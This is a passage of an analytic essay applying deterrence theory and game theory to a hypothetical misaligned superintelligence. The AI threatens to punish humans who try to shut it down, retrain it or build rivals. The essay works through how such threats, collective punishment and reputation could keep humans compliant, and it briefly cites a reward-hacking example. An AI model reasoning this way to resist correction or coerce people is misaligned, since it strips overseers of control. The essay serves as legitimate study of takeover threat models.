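# Conditional deterrence and coexistence between humans and a powerful misaligned AI

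## What the arrangement is and what it would need in order to last

Conditional deterrence between humans and an artificial intelligence is a hypothetical arrangement in which an AI strong enough to defeat humanity leaves people alone unless they commit certain acts, which it punishes. Humans do not control the AI, but they go on running most of their own affairs. Whether such a peace could last depends partly on old questions about threats between states and partly on features of the AI that no state has.

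Suppose an AI has become able to win a war against humanity. It announces a conditional retaliation policy, under which it will leave people alone unless they try to shut it down, alter it or build a rival to it, and will punish anyone who does. People keep their cities, governments and trade, and the AI keeps its data centres, which it uses for its own purposes. There is no court or stronger power to enforce the terms, a condition that *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) describes as statelessness.

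### What kind of AI this is

The AI in this case is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and other humans do not want pursued. An AI can be misaligned without malice. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026), a law review article, gives the example of an AI that learned to steer a boat in the video game CoastRunners. Its designers rewarded it for hitting balloons along the race course, and it learned to circle in a small lagoon and hit the same balloons repeatedly instead of finishing the race. Designers of a game-playing program can correct the reward and retrain the program, but the AI in this case forbids humans to correct it in that way.

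Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, defines a misaligned agent more narrowly, as one whose reward function (the score it acts to maximise) contains no penalty for harming or disempowering humans. Such an agent is indifferent to whether humans are harmed. It attacks them if attacking brings more reward than leaving them alone, and otherwise leaves them alone. This indifference makes a bargain with it conceivable.

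A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every cognitive task. A system that outdid the best engineers, generals and negotiators at their own work would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can do only one thing. Cognitive ability is different from power, so a superintelligence confined to one building, with no machines to command and no people willing to help it, might well lose a war. The running case assumes the AI has turned its ability into power.

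### Threats and assurances

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote during the Cold War, contributed most to the theory of threats. His book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) treated conflicts as bargaining problems, in which each side wants the larger share but both can gain from a settlement. Biddle's *Coercion Theory* (2020) traces social scientists' sustained interest in coercion to Schelling's later book, *Arms and Influence* (1966).

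Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, distinguishes taking something by brute force from making its owner give it up. His example is Genghis Khan, who early in his career killed the peoples he defeated, on the principle that the victor could be safe only if they were dead. Later he kept captives alive and marched them in front of his army, so that anyone who resisted would kill them first. An AI that strikes first, permanently removing humanity as a danger without waiting for anyone to cross a line, follows the early policy. A policy of conditional retaliation belongs with the later one, since it makes humanity something close to a hostage.

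Schelling points out that coercion works only between parties whose interests are not absolutely opposed. If one side's pain were the other's greatest delight, the two would go on hurting each other. A bargain is possible when the threatening side gains little from inflicting pain and more from compliance. An AI with Saklakov's kind of indifference meets that condition, but one whose goals required the absence of humans would not.

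Deterrence prevents an act by threatening the actor with consequences that outweigh the benefit. It can work by punishment, as a jail sentence does, or by denial, as a wall does when it persuades a burglar that he will fail. Schelling observes that societies deal with criminals mostly by hurting them afterwards, or threatening to, and much less by surrounding everyone with walls and armed guards. An AI could use denial by keeping copies of itself where no human can reach them, or punishment by threatening to black out the city of whoever attacks it. If it could block every forbidden act without effort, it would have no use for threats. The arrangement therefore presupposes that the AI can win a war, but that guarding against every hostile project in the world would take more of its resources than threatening the people who might start one.

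In *The Art of Commitment*, the next chapter of the same book, Schelling distinguishes deterrence from what he named compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. "Stay out of my field or I will shoot" is deterrence, while "Leave my field by noon or I will shoot" is compellence. The deterrer makes the threat and then waits, indefinitely if the threat works. The compeller has to set a deadline and specify how much compliance is enough, and usually has to start inflicting the harm before anyone believes the threat.

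Most of the AI's terms in the running case are deterrent, because people can comply by continuing not to attack it. The ban on rivals is harder to classify. A company that has never built a powerful AI can comply by not starting, but a company halfway through building one has to stop. That raises the questions Schelling attaches to compellence, such as whether the company must halt its training runs, delete its existing models or dismantle its data centres, and by when. An AI that wanted this policy to hold would have reason to announce it before anyone had made much progress on a rival.

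Every such threat implies a promise, called assurance, that complying will prevent the punishment. "One more step and I shoot" deters only if the listener believes that stopping will save him. Schelling sometimes kept a child in order with the vague prospect of his anger, but the threat lost its force when another child pointed out that he was already angry. Salib and Goldstein apply the same logic to AIs. An AI has nothing to fear from further penalties if it already expects humans to switch it off. Likewise, humans who expected the AI to kill them in any case would have every reason to try to shut it down while they could.

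Assurance usefully accumulates in a deterrent arrangement. Each year in which people comply and the AI leaves them alone is some evidence that it means to keep its word, though weaker evidence if the AI is only waiting for a better moment. In *National Security Strategy*, a set of university lecture notes, Slantchev (2014) reasons from the role of assurance that whoever wants to deter should make the status quo pleasant enough that losing it would hurt the other side. An AI that followed this rule would leave people with much more than bare survival.

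### Where the red line runs

The red line is the act, or class of acts, that triggers retaliation. In the running case the AI draws it, and nobody negotiates over its position. Three kinds of human act might fall on the wrong side:

- attacks on the AI itself, such as cutting its power, deleting its copies or retraining it;
- the building of rival systems, which might extend to the chips and data centres that a rival would need;
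- harm to third parties whose welfare figures in the AI's goals, for instance other AI systems, animals or some group of people.

Much depends on how broadly the AI interprets the list. In their model of human-AI conflict, Salib and Goldstein count as a human "attack" anything that keeps the AI from pursuing its goals, including shutdown, retraining and total control. They also note that software companies routinely retire old versions and replace them with better ones. An AI that adopted their definition would treat such a replacement as an attack.

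A narrow reading has the opposite weakness, since people can get past the line in small steps. Schelling calls this salami tactics and gives the example of a child who has been told not to go into the water. The child sits on the bank with bare feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little, and no single step looks like disobedience. Researchers could approach an AI's red line in the same way, by studying a stolen copy of the system, then editing the copy, then testing the edit on some minor part of the running original. States rarely go to war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across a border, so every commitment has some threshold below which it does not apply, and that threshold is usually unclear. Schelling's remedy is a reputation for occasionally overreacting. That would discourage probing, but it weakens assurance, because people who comply can no longer be sure they are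 safe.

### Who deters whom

In the running case the AI deters humans. The reverse is also possible, and most proposals concern it. Salib and Goldstein sketch a system that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, which might harm an AI severely and people only modestly. *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms* (2021) argues that humans can deter a superintelligence only if they have a credible ability to destroy it. It also raises the possibility that a superintelligence might acquire the ability to destroy humankind. Each side would then deter the other, as in the Cold War condition of mutual assured destruction, in which any nuclear attack would bring one in return. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a regime that differs from all three, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter one another from bids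 for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects.

The worth of the AI's promise depends partly on whether humans can also deter the AI. If humans have no threat of their own and nothing else to bargain with, the AI's restraint depends entirely on its own preferences, and people can only hope that these do not change. An arrangement that begins with the AI deterring humans may therefore have to become mutual to last.

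### How powerful the AI is

Salib and Goldstein sort misaligned AIs into three levels of power. Humans can reliably control a low-power system however much its goals conflict with theirs. The article's example is GPT-4, which OpenAI could switch off at once. A high-power system could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to. A moderate-power system has roughly human-level abilities, though they may be well above or below that level. It has some chance of escaping or ending human control, but an all-out conflict carries real risks for it.

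They think strategy matters mainly for AI systems of moderate power. A low-power system has no decision to make, because an attack would fail. A high-power system may need nothing from humans and face no danger in destroying them, in which case no law, threat or offer would alter what it does. Only a moderate-power system has to weigh conflict against peace, in a decision that humans can influence by changing what it stands to gain or lose from each.

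Whether this puts the running case out of reach depends on which of the article's two tests of high power is used. The article defines a high-power AI as one that would reliably win a conflict, which seems to cover an AI "able to defeat humanity". Its later argument depends on whether winning would be worth more to the AI than continued cooperation. On that test, an AI is high-power only if it would lose almost nothing in a conflict and gain nothing from trade with humans. Such an AI would need weapons that are cheap, leave the world's resources intact and act too fast for people to destroy anything in defeat. An AI could be certain of victory and still fall well short of that, for example if the war would leave it with burnt-out chip factories. The second test is better for the present question, because a party that would lose a lot by winning still has a reason to keep the peace. In the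 running case, the AI is certain to win, but whether it would profit from winning is an open question.

### What it means for the peace to be stable

Game theory is the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its models consist of players, the moves open to them, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the outcomes for each player. If peace gives an AI 60 units of whatever it values and war gives it 50 after all losses, it prefers peace. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In the stag hunt, a standard example, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each does best by hunting whatever they expect the other to hunt, so hunting the stag together and chasing rabbits separately are both equilibria. Which one occurs depends on what the hunters expect of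 each other.

Models of human-AI conflict usually have two players, "humans" and "the AI". Salib and Goldstein defend this as the ordinary simplification in the study of war, where a whole state counts as one actor. But if the AI's policy is to retaliate when humans cross a red line, treating humans as one player hides the fact that a single laboratory can cross it against the wishes of everyone else.

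With these terms it is possible to say what "lasting" means. A stable coexistence has to pass three tests.

The arrangement can last only if neither side would gain by breaking it. Saklakov proves a version of this condition. In his model, if the AI loses nothing by attempting a takeover, no peace is stable, because either the AI attacks or humans foresee the attack and try to shut it down first. Peace can be an equilibrium only if the AI would end up worse off by fighting. He expects this to hold mainly for AIs that are aligned or tightly constrained. But the condition concerns only payoffs, so a misaligned AI could meet it if it would lose enough in a war. His proof also assumes that humans can shut the AI down. In the running case they largely can't, which gives them less reason to move first but doesn't change the AI's side of the condition.

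The peace must also survive mistakes. The AI might take a power cut caused by a storm at a data centre for an attack, or a false report might convince a government that the AI is about to strike. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, a survey of the economic theory of war, show how fear alone can cause a war when striking first brings an advantage. Two sides that would both prefer peace attack because each suspects that the other is about to. This is a coordination failure in a stag hunt, and economists and political scientists call the result a pre-emptive war. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that failures of information are especially likely between humans and AIs, because AI capabilities are hard to measure, AI systems' inner workings are hard to interpret, and the two sides analyse information differently. Even a peace with just a one per cent chance of accidental collapse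 each year has only about even odds of lasting seventy years.

Finally, the arrangement must survive changes in relative power. Baliga and Sjöström distinguish pre-emptive war from preventive war, which a party starts to stop the balance from moving against it. In the running case, the balance could move either way. The AI may improve until it no longer needs anything that humans offer. Humans may develop defences, or come close to building a rival, and give the AI a reason to strike while it is still ahead. In both cases, a promise that suited everyone when the AI made it becomes one that somebody would gain by breaking. Theorists of war call this a commitment problem.

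A peace that passed all three tests would have to meet five requirements.

1. The threat restrains humans. Those who could cross the red line have to know where it runs, believe in the punishment and care about it, and the rest of humanity has to be able to stop the few who do not.
2. The AI would carry out the threat. Retaliation uses up resources and cannot undo the act that provoked it, so people may doubt that it would come.
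3. The AI gains less by a first strike than by keeping the peace, even though it would win.
4. Humans have something to withhold in return. It might be their labour, or the ability to ruin what the AI would otherwise seize. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* adds future production, which an AI cannot steal because it does not yet exist.
5. Something protects the arrangement against shifts of power and against mistakes, so that one false alarm or one leap in capability does not end it.

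## Whether the threat would restrain humans

A threat restrains people only if crossing the red line looks worse to them than staying behind it. Take a company that could secretly build a rival to the AI. Let B be what the company would gain from the rival, and L what it would lose if the AI retaliated, compared with what it would have had by complying. The AI may not retaliate at all. It must first notice the project and trace it to the right company, which it does with probability q, and then carry out its threat, which it does with probability m. The company should therefore expect to lose q × m × L by crossing the line, and the threat deters it if

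q × m × L > B.

*The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (Stigler, 1974) applies the same arithmetic to crime. As a first approximation, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected punishment of $100.

Suppose that peace is worth 100 units to the company and that retaliation would leave it with nothing, so L is 100. The rival would be worth another 30. If the AI has an 80 per cent chance of identifying the company and a 50 per cent chance of then acting, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.5 × 100, or 40. This exceeds the gain of 30, so the company does not go ahead. If better concealment cut the chance of identification to 50 per cent, the expected loss would fall to 25 and the company would go ahead. This assumes that the company keeps its gain even when the AI punishes it. If retaliation destroyed the rival too, then with the original 80 per cent chance of identification, the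 company would keep the 30 units only in the 60 per cent of cases without punishment. Its expected gain would fall to 18, which makes deterrence easier.

All of these numbers represent the company's beliefs, so a company that overestimates its secrecy will cross a line that a better-informed competitor would not.

If humans attack the AI itself, success would remove the punisher, so the probability m cannot exceed the chance that the attack fails. For a plan with a 90 per cent chance of success, the expected loss in the example is at most 0.8 × 0.1 × 100, or 8. The threat is therefore weakest against the attacks that endanger the AI most, though attacks this likely to succeed would be rare against an AI that can win a war and keeps spare copies of itself.

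### What people have left to lose

L measures the difference between two futures, so it shrinks if the future under compliance looks bad. Suppose the company thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that the AI will destroy it however well it behaves. L then falls from 100 to 75 and the expected loss from 40 to 30, which only equals the gain. If the company distrusts the AI any more than this, the threat fails, even though the AI is just as strong and as willing to punish. Distrust also raises B, because getting rid of the AI is worth more to people who expect it to attack.

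Stigler's principle of marginal deterrence explains why severity cannot make up for this. An offender holds back from a worse act because of the extra penalty it would bring. If the law cuts off a thief's hand for taking $5, he may as well take $5,000, and if it executes people for minor assault, it gives them no further reason not to murder. Salib and Goldstein cite Stigler in arguing that further penalties cannot deter an AI that already expects to be shut down. They propose giving AIs legal rights, such as the right to make contracts and hold property, partly because rights can make an AI better off than it would otherwise expect to be.

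In the running case the positions are reversed, and the AI has to leave people with something to lose. It also has to punish minor offences less severely than major ones. If it threatens to destroy any company that even probes its servers, a company that has already done so, perhaps through one careless employee, has no reason to stop short of a full assault.

States with overwhelming force have often failed to get their way by threats. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, cites a count in which the stronger side succeeded only 36 per cent of the time when it tried to make a target act. He blames the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable also make the promise not to punish a compliant target less believable. During the 1990s, Iraq's leaders came to believe that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could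 have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. The 36 per cent figure covers attempts to make a target act, rather than to deter it from acting, so it applies more to the AI's ban on rivals than to its ban on attacks.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) tested the effect of power on threats and promises separately. It gave 1,028 Americans an invented crisis in which China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to a group of islands. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. The crisis also varied in whether China had kept an earlier territorial bargain with Vietnam or had gone on to demand more. Chinese superiority made China's threat about 0.4 points more credible on a five-point scale and its promise about 0.2 points less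 credible. A record of restraint made the promise about 0.3 points more credible, did not change the credibility of the threat, and made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist.

Overall, power helped China in the experiment. Cebul and his co-authors point out that the typical respondent doubted the threat to begin with, so more power could make it more believable. Where people already believe a threat, more power could mainly make the promise less believable. An AI that everyone expects to win a war is close to this second case. The experiment concerned a dispute over islands between two familiar states, and respondents could draw on those states' past behaviour, while a new AI would have no such record. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

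Pauly also describes how demands become entangled, so that meeting one does not avert punishment over another. South Africa's government saw little point in giving up its nuclear weapons programme while it expected sanctions over apartheid to continue regardless. An AI that cared about animals might create the same problem if it forbade both rival AIs and factory farming. A country that could not end factory farming quickly would expect punishment anyway, so it would have less reason not to build a rival AI. Pauly's remedy is to attach a separate punishment to each demand, so that partial compliance still avoids some of the punishment.

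### Many actors, with different stakes

Suppose that, instead of a single company, 100 groups could cross the line, including laboratories, armed forces and criminal organisations, and that each has a 0.1 per cent chance of doing so in any year. Over 20 years that makes 2,000 group-years. If the groups act independently, the chance that nobody crosses is 0.999^2000, or about 13.5 per cent. The chance rises to about 82 per cent if there are only ten groups, or if each group is ten times less likely to cross.

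Real groups would not be fully independent. A visible punishment might frighten the others for years, while published instructions for building a powerful AI cheaply would raise the chance of a crossing for every group at the same time. One crossing also does not have to end the peace. Legal systems survive crime, and Stigler notes that societies tolerate some of it because complete enforcement would cost too much. The example produces two crossings in 20 years on average. Humanity could survive that if the AI responded to each crossing with a limited punishment of the group responsible, but not if its policy was to destroy humanity at the first offence.

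Some of the 100 groups may be impossible to deter. Baliga and Sjöström use the term "dominant strategy hawk" for a player who attacks whatever the other side does. A sect that wanted humanity to end would be one, since retaliation would give it what it wanted. In their model, even a few such players can do great damage. Each side knows that the other might be a hawk, so the peaceful players with the least to lose from fighting attack first out of fear. That makes an attack more likely, which leads players with more to lose to attack too, until under some assumptions everyone does. The people in the running case could not win by attacking first, but an AI that couldn't identify the few hawks might come to suspect the whole population.

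Ordinary governments can also accept terrible risks. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that leaders who see a conflict as a struggle for survival may prefer a 10 per cent chance of human extinction to a 99 per cent chance of losing a war. For a state in that position, B includes escape from defeat. A threat that restrains the state in peacetime might fail when it is losing a war, if a forbidden AI is the only weapon that could save it.

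The benefits and harms of crossing also fall on different people. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI company that shuts down a misaligned system and replaces it with a better one keeps the benefit, while the risk of retaliation falls on anyone the AI expects to take the company's side, possibly all of humanity. Suppose retaliation would do 1,000 units of harm to the world, including 20 to the company, and the other numbers stay the same. The world's expected loss is 400 units, far more than the company's gain of 30, but the company's own expected loss is only 8, so it goes ahead. Making the punishment worse for everyone else changes the company's decision only if its managers care about everyone else, and a selfish manager would count even a threat to kill all humans only as a threat to their own life.

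### Punishing the culprit or punishing everyone

Targeted punishment puts the loss on whoever took the benefit. If the AI could always identify the company and make it bear the full consequences, a decision that was bad for the world would usually be bad for the company too. The other groups would also see that compliance had kept them safe.

They would have to believe it, though. In *First They Came for the Others* (2026), a game-theoretic study of divide-and-conquer, a bystander who watches an attacker strike someone else stays out only while she thinks the danger to herself is low enough. People who watched the AI destroy one laboratory would have to decide whether it was enforcing a rule or starting a series of attacks. The study also considers bystanders who misjudge their position, including one who wrongly acts as if staying neutral made her safer. Such errors might keep people from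 resisting for a while, but they would be a poor basis for a long peace.

Targeted punishment also depends on finding the right target, and governments have failed at this in cyberspace. In 1998 the US Department of Defense traced intrusions into its computers to Abu Dhabi, suspected Iraq and sent a strike team there. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts this case and models the problem. Several potential attackers face one defender, who receives an unreliable signal about whether an attack took place and who was behind it. The defender benefits from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off after hitting an innocent one.

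The potential attackers in this model affect one another even though none of them cares what happens to the others. If one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more, and the others less, after any attack. The others then face less risk of retaliation and become more aggressive too. In the running case, a single state known to be reckless could lower q for every laboratory in the world.

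A superintelligence would presumably investigate attacks better than the Department of Defense did, but Baliga and colleagues show that better attribution does not always improve deterrence. Deterrence improves when a defender detects more attacks and the culprits are no harder to identify, or when it misses an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. Detecting more attacks that are hard to attribute can weaken deterrence, and so can seeking too much certainty. An AI that investigated until it was nearly sure might let off culprits whom it would once have punished on reasonable suspicion.

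The threat also deters less if the AI sometimes blames innocent parties. Stigler notes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it narrows the difference between what the guilty and the innocent can expect. Suppose the AI has an 80 per cent chance of blaming the company if the company crosses the line, and a 20 per cent chance of blaming it for someone else's crossing if it complies. Only the difference of 60 percentage points gives the company a reason to comply. With m at 0.5 and L at 100, the deterrent is worth 30 units instead of 40, and the company is indifferent between crossing and complying.

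Some actors might want the AI to make this mistake. According to American authorities, Russia's military intelligence agency disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to cast suspicion on North Korea. When Baliga and colleagues let attackers in their model imitate one another, the most likely targets for imitation were those already known for aggression and those whose attacks are easy to detect and attribute. The imitator in their model wants only to escape blame. A state that wanted its enemy destroyed would have a stronger motive, since the AI's retaliation would destroy that enemy. A harsher threat would tempt such a state more, because raising the penalty increases B for the deceiver as well as L for the victim of the deception.

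An AI that could not find the culprit might punish a whole group, such as every company in a city or every citizen of a country. Fewer of the guilty would then escape, but many innocent people would suffer with them. Dillbary and Miceli (2023), in *Of Sinners and Scapegoats*, review the argument that such penalties lead group members to watch one another before a crime and give up the offender after it. They find that the few articles on the subject mostly praise these effects and, with some exceptions, ignore the drawbacks. They do not recommend group punishment, and they conclude that even enforcers who sincerely want to deter crime discount or ignore the harm to innocent members.

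How well collective punishment works depends on how much control the group has over its members. Engineers on a project may notice that a colleague is training a forbidden model, but farmers two thousand kilometres away will not. *Collective Sanctions in Classical Athens* finds that the Athenians saw group punishment mainly as a practical tool, but that the usual theory of it, in which the state delegates deterrence to the group, explains only a small subset of the cases.

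Punishing all of humanity for any crossing would weaken the threat, because a group could be punished even if it never crossed the line. In the earlier example, each of 100 groups has a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of crossing. If the AI detects and punishes 40 per cent of crossings, a company that never crosses still has only about a 45 per cent chance of getting through 20 years without being punished for a crossing by one of the other 99 groups. If the company would lose everything whenever punishment came, L falls from 100 to 45 and the expected loss from crossing falls to 18, which is too small to deter the company from crossing for a 30-unit gain.

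*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds a similar weakness in the race to build advanced AI. A state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives if its ability to retaliate is secure, but a developer that waits in the AI race still suffers the full disaster if the leader loses control of its system. The paper doesn't consider threats made by an AI, but if an AI retaliated against humans collectively, people who had complied would be in much the same position as the developer who waits.

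### Crossing by small steps

Salami tactics let people get the benefit of crossing a vague line without ever committing an act worth punishing. The term goes back at least to the late 1940s. *Salami Tactics* (2021) recounts that the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to cut ever larger pieces from their own party, like slices of a sausage. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, when both superpowers used it against each other's spheres of influence.

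An intruder using this method tests a commitment by flying over a border or stopping a convoy. If he meets resistance, he calls it an accident or blames a subordinate. If nobody objects, he does it again on a larger scale and treats the first occasion as a precedent. Clearer drafting can help, but Schelling thought it impossible to define most commitments in exact detail, and even carefully written statutes leave areas of doubt. A ban on "rival systems" would need a threshold for how capable a program must be to count as a rival. Any threshold would encourage projects that stopped just below it, and researchers could then combine several of them.

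Suppose the company divides its forbidden project into 20 steps, each worth 1.5 units. If the AI ignores steps this small, m is zero for every step, and the company ends up with all 30 units. By then the AI may face what Baliga and Sjöström call a fait accompli, in which one side has already acted and the other must either fight or give way. The AI would then have to force someone to dismantle a working rival, which it could have prevented by deterring the first step.

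Small steps can also lead to a war that nobody chose. In the 1750s the French and British governments built forts and sent expeditions into the disputed Ohio River Valley to strengthen their claims. Baliga and Sjöström cite the historian Patrice Higonnet's view that neither government wanted war, but that local commanders clashed and neither side could then back down. Laboratory directors who tested how much an AI would tolerate could, like those commanders, start a war that neither side wanted.

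Schelling's remedy was to overreact occasionally, which he compared to placing a booby trap at random. If the AI destroyed the company for 5 per cent of the small steps it traced, the expected loss per step would be 0.8 × 0.05 × 100, or 4 units, which is more than a gain of 1.5. But this policy would also punish honest mistakes. An innocent group that made one small misstep a year would face a 4 per cent chance of destruction each year and would have about a 44 per cent chance of lasting 20 years.

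### Milder penalties, human police and prevention

Graduated penalties would avoid most of that damage. If the AI took 5 units for a small step, with q at 0.8 and m at 0.5 as before, the expected loss would be 2 units, which still exceeds the gain of 1.5. An innocent mistake would cost 5 units instead of everything. Stigler recommended that both the penalty and detection effort should rise with the seriousness of the offence. He also suggested treating an offender's record as evidence, because a first offence may be close to an accident but repeated offences reveal a settled tendency. An AI could likewise forgive one unexplained test and punish the tenth severely.

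Keeping a record has another advantage against salami tactics, because dividing a project into steps gives the AI more chances to notice it. Stigler's formula for the probability of catching someone at least once in n offences is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of catching him each time. If the AI has a 20 per cent chance of noticing each small step, it has about a 99 per cent chance of noticing at least one of 20 steps.

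Graduated penalties have limits. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, study people who can choose how far to take a harmful activity. They find that, for the less harmful acts, expected penalties should rise more slowly than the harm does, and that some very minor acts should be legal. An AI that followed this advice would not punish the smallest encroachments past its line. Baliga and colleagues add that a new, milder form of retaliation can sometimes weaken deterrence. The likely reason is that a defender with a mild option may use it when it would otherwise have struck hard.

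Humans could also police one another. Governments already license dangerous work and inspect factories, and they could do the same for large data centres on the AI's behalf. If policing cut each group's yearly chance of crossing from 0.1 to 0.01 per cent, the chance of 20 years without a crossing would rise from 13.5 to 82 per cent. Governments would have to act together, since a strict country might otherwise fall behind one that let its laboratories continue.

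A government that discovered a secret laboratory might also hesitate to report it, for fear that the AI would punish the whole country. Pauly found that Iraq admitted to about as much of its past weapons work as it thought its opponents already knew. He recommends that a coercer share what it knows, so that the target can confess without revealing anything new. An AI could go further and promise not to punish a country that exposed and closed its own forbidden projects.

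The AI might prefer to prevent violations itself. Schelling noted that a country with enough force does not need to bargain, because it can disarm and confine its opponent and deny him access to what he wants. An AI could put monitoring software into every advanced chip, read researchers' messages and shut down any suspicious computation. It would then not have to worry about people who cannot be deterred, or about whether anyone believed its threats. But it would be controlling people rather than deterring them, and they would no longer run most of their own affairs.

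Partial control can also weaken deterrence. Suppose inspection raised q from 0.8 to 0.95 but made life under the peace so much worse that L fell from 100 to 70. The expected loss from crossing the line would drop from 40 to about 33, even though the AI would catch nearly everyone who crossed it. People living under such inspection would also gain more from getting rid of the AI, so B would rise.

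## Whether the AI would carry out the threat

The company in the earlier example could gain 30 units from a rival but has 100 to lose and an 80 per cent chance of being discovered. The threat deters the company only if it thinks the AI is more than 37.5 per cent likely to punish it after tracing the project. This perceived likelihood is the threat's credibility.

The company has reason to doubt that the AI would carry out its threat, because punishing the company would have some downside for the AI and could not undo what the company had done. Destroying a finished rival AI would remove a danger, so the AI would have a reason to do that even if it had never threatened anyone. But if the company expected to lose only the rival, it would be risking no more than its investment. To deter the company, the AI may have to threaten something worse, such as ruining it, which would bring the AI no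 direct benefit once the rival was gone.

Nuclear strategists faced this difficulty in the 1950s. According to *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality* (Kroon 1996), they conceded that a full nuclear exchange would be suicidal and therefore irrational, but held that seriously threatening one could be rational if the threat prevented an attack. Critics asked how a sane government could mean such a threat, since it would have to carry it out only after deterrence had failed.

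### Solving the game backwards

A game with two moves shows when a threat is empty. The company moves first and either complies or crosses the line. If it crosses, the AI either punishes it or does nothing. The payoffs below fill in specific numbers for a model of shops and their competitors that Kreps and Wilson (1982) analysed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*.

| What happens | Company's payoff | AI's payoff |
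|---|---|---|
| The company complies | 0 | 2 |
| The company crosses and the AI lets it pass | 0.5 | 0 |
| The company crosses and the AI punishes it | −0.5 | −1 |

Game theorists solve such a game by starting from its last move. After a crossing, the AI gets 0 if it does nothing and −1 if it punishes, so it does nothing. The company foresees this and crosses, because it gets 0.5 from crossing and 0 from not crossing.

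The game has a second equilibrium, in which the AI plans to punish and the company complies because it expects punishment. Neither would gain by changing only its own strategy, since the AI never has to carry out its plan if the company complies. But the company is complying because of a threat that the AI would not carry out. The German economist Reinhard Selten ruled out such equilibria with a stricter test, subgame perfection, which Econlib dates to 1965. It requires each player's strategy to be the best available from every point in the game, including points that the players never reach. The AI's plan fails this test because punishing would be the worse choice for the AI once the company had crossed.

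Different payoffs would reverse the answer. If the AI would lose 2 units by leaving the crossing unpunished, perhaps because the rival would compete with it for chips, and only 1 by punishing, it would prefer to punish. The company would foresee that too and would comply.

### Punishing one to deter the next

The AI would face many companies, and punishing the first might deter the rest. Selten (1974) examined this idea in *The Chain Store Paradox*, using the example of a chain store with branches in 20 towns and a potential competitor in each. In the AI's version, 20 companies decide one after another whether to cross, and each knows what happened to those before it.

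No company follows the last one, so the AI has nobody left to deter and lets it cross. The nineteenth company knows this. Punishing it could not change what the last one does, so the AI would let it cross too. The same reasoning applies to the eighteenth and so on back to the first, so all 20 cross unpunished. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out an odd consequence in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*. Even if the AI had punished the first ten companies, the eleventh would still expect to go unpunished, because nothing in its reasoning depends on what the AI has done before. Selten himself called the gap between the theory and plausible behaviour "disturbing".

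Kreps and Wilson solved this problem by adding a small doubt. Suppose every company thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the AI prefers punishing a crossing to letting it pass. An AI without that preference then has a reason to act as if it had it. If it lets one crossing pass, the companies learn that it lacks the preference, and all later companies cross. If it punishes the crossing, it loses 1 unit but preserves the doubt, and it gains 2 units from each later company that complies.

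With the payoffs in the table, the first 17 companies comply and the AI never has to punish them. The eighteenth crosses, because so few companies remain that a reputation for punishing is worth little to the AI. An AI with ordinary preferences would punish it only a third of the time. There is also a 10 per cent chance that the AI likes punishing, so the company's total risk of punishment is 40 per cent. Deterring it would take a risk of more than 50 per cent.

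In general, when n companies have yet to decide, the next of them complies if the doubt is greater than b^n, where b is its gain from an unpunished crossing. With b at 0.5 and ten companies left, a doubt of one in a thousand is enough. More doubt is needed when crossing is more tempting. If a company gained 0.9 units from an unpunished crossing and lost only 0.1 from a punished one, even the first of 20 companies would cross despite a 10 per cent doubt.

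Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a different doubt: the challengers suspect that the defender follows a fixed rule and will repeat whatever it did before. They also find that a reputation is worth more the more often its owner can use it and the more its owner cares about the future. Economists measure that care with a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a payoff one period from now as a fraction of its value today. Suppose the AI faces a new challenger every period forever, gains 2 units from each one that complies, and has a discount factor of 0.9. All future compliance is then worth 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9), or 18 units today. If one lapse would end that compliance, the AI should be willing to give up as much as 18 units to punish a single company. Endless challengers also allow many other equilibria, though, including some in which nobody fears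 the AI.

An AI that expected to live alongside people for centuries would not know which challenger would be its last, so it would have a good reason to protect its reputation by carrying out limited punishments that others can see. Reputation would give it no reason to destroy humanity, because nobody would be left to deter.

### Whether carrying out a useless threat can be rational

Philosophers have also studied cases where reputation gives no reason to carry out a threat. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, since spies would discover a bluff. Retaliation would kill millions of innocent people and protect nobody. Kavka concludes that forming the intention would be right, although acting on it would be wrong. He also concludes that a rational and morally good leader could not form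 the intention, and so might have a duty to become a worse person in order to form it.

A misaligned AI might have no moral scruples, but Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, notes that the same puzzle arises for anyone who merely wants to serve their own ends. In that form it comes from three claims:

1. An agent should form an intention if forming it serves its aims best.
2. Retaliation after a failed threat serves none of the agent's aims, so it is irrational.
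3. A rational agent cannot intend to do what it knows would be irrational.

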